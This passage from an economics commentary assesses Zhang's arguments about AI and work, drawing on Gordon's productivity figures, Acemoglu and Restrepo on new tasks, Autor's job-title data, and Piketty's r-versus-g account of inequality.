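According to Zhang, early industrial technology lengthened supply chains, and later automation shortened them. The motor car, for example, put farriers and hay dealers out of work but needed steel, rubber, petrol, paved roads, garages and insurance, all of which employed people. A self-service checkout shortens the chain by removing a person between the goods and the customer without adding many others.

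The second half is doubtful as a description of supply chains. From about 1990 to 2008, computers and cheap communications allowed companies to spread production over many countries, so that a phone might contain parts from dozens of suppliers. Some evidence does support Zhang. In a 2012 study of the United States, Thibault Fally found that the average number of production stages had fallen over about fifty years. However, much of such a fall can come from people buying more services, which has little to do with robots.

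The argument works better if it is about tasks. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo distinguish between technology that automates workers' tasks and technology that creates new tasks for them. In the United States between 1947 and 1987, automation reduced the demand for labour by about 0.48% a year, and new tasks raised it by about 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, the loss rose to about 0.70% a year and the gain fell to about 0.35%. This well-documented change is close to what Zhang describes, though it happened over decades and before modern AI.

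### What the productivity figures measure

Zhang also contrasts productivity growth of 1.89% a year in 1920–1970 with 1.03% in 1994–2004. Both figures match those for the United States in Robert Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). They refer to growth in total factor productivity, which is how efficiently an economy uses its labour and capital. If output grows by 3%, and extra workers and machines account for 2 points of that, total factor productivity has grown by 1%.

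Gordon also gives figures for the periods on either side of the computer boom, and they change the picture:

| Period | Growth per year | Years to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 1.89% | 37 |
| 1970–1994 | 0.57% | 122 |
| 1994–2004 | 1.03% | 68 |
| 2004–2014 | 0.40% | 174 |

As Zhang suggests, computers and the internet did less for productivity than electricity and the combustion engine. Productivity growth did recover between 1994 and 2004 after two weaker decades, but the recovery soon faded.

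The figures don't show that computers destroyed work. Total factor productivity doesn't measure employment, and the number of Americans with jobs rose by about 16 million between 1994 and 2004. If anything, slow productivity growth counts against a theory of mass replacement, because output per worker should rise sharply when machines take over a large share of the work. Zhang can reply that AI will be different from the personal computer, which is quite possible, but then the computer's record isn't much of a guide to what AI will do.

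### Whether new tasks will appear

The main reply to Zhang is that people are bad at imagining future jobs. David Autor and colleagues reported in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that didn't exist in 1940. People who worried about farm machinery in 1940 could not have foreseen that web design would become a job.

Gao makes this reply about China. Gao argues that the production systems associated with Ford, Toyota and the Windows–Intel alliance each broke up older industries and created new kinds of employment, and that AI is beginning a fourth such change. Gao expects the new jobs to come from fitting AI to particular industries. This means translating each industry's tacit knowledge and physical processes into a form the system can use, which will take many people in engineering, consulting and other services to manufacturers. Zhang's second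 principle is therefore an argument against Zhang's forecast for as long as the projection stays incomplete.

But such work may be temporary, because once a system has learned what the experienced welders know, the factory no longer needs the people who translated that knowledge. And if Feng is right that models learn skills faster than schools can teach them, there could be plenty of new tasks but very few new jobs.

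### Piketty and the "high-level Middle Ages"

Zhang then turns to who would own the gains, drawing on Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). Piketty compares *r*, the return on capital from profits, rent and interest, with *g*, the growth rate of the economy. When *r* is larger than *g*, existing fortunes can grow faster than the economy.

If returns are 5% a year and the economy grows 1% a year, a family that reinvests all its returns for fifty years multiplies its wealth by about 11.5, while the economy grows by a factor of about 1.6. The family's fortune is then seven times as large relative to the economy as when it began. If the family instead spends four-fifths of its returns every year, its wealth still grows as fast as the economy.

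AI could change both *r* and *g*. If growth rose to 4% and the return stayed at 5%, the same fortune would grow only about 60% relative to the economy over fifty years. But owning the machines that do most of the work would probably bring in more than 5%, so the gap could easily widen. The formula also leaves out how much of *g* reaches people who live on wages. In Zhang's scenario, a worker with no savings might gain nothing from an economy growing at 4%, a worse outcome than *r* and *g* alone would indicate.

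Piketty's account of the past has critics too. Matthew Rognlie (2015) found that housing explained most of the long-run increase in capital's share of income in rich countries. Expensive flats in Shanghai are a source of inequality, but we can learn little from them about what happens when a few companies own the AI.

Zhang calls one possible outcome the "high-level Middle Ages". The phrase suggests a society with very advanced technology in which a small class owns nearly everything and birth matters more than effort. It also resembles the historian Mark Elvin's term "high-level equilibrium trap" (1973). Elvin argued that late imperial China didn't industrialize because labour was so cheap that there was little reason to invest in machines. Zhang fears something like the reverse, a society in which cheap machines leave little reason to employ people.

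The medieval comparison may be too hopeful in one respect, because lords depended on peasants to work the land. After the Black Death killed at least a third of England's population in 1348–49, the surviving labourers could demand higher pay, and Parliament's attempts to hold wages down largely failed. People whose labour nobody needed would not have that leverage. They might be much better fed than medieval peasants, but their share of the wealth would depend on politics, including whether the state was willing to tax the owners and pay something like Feng's dividend.
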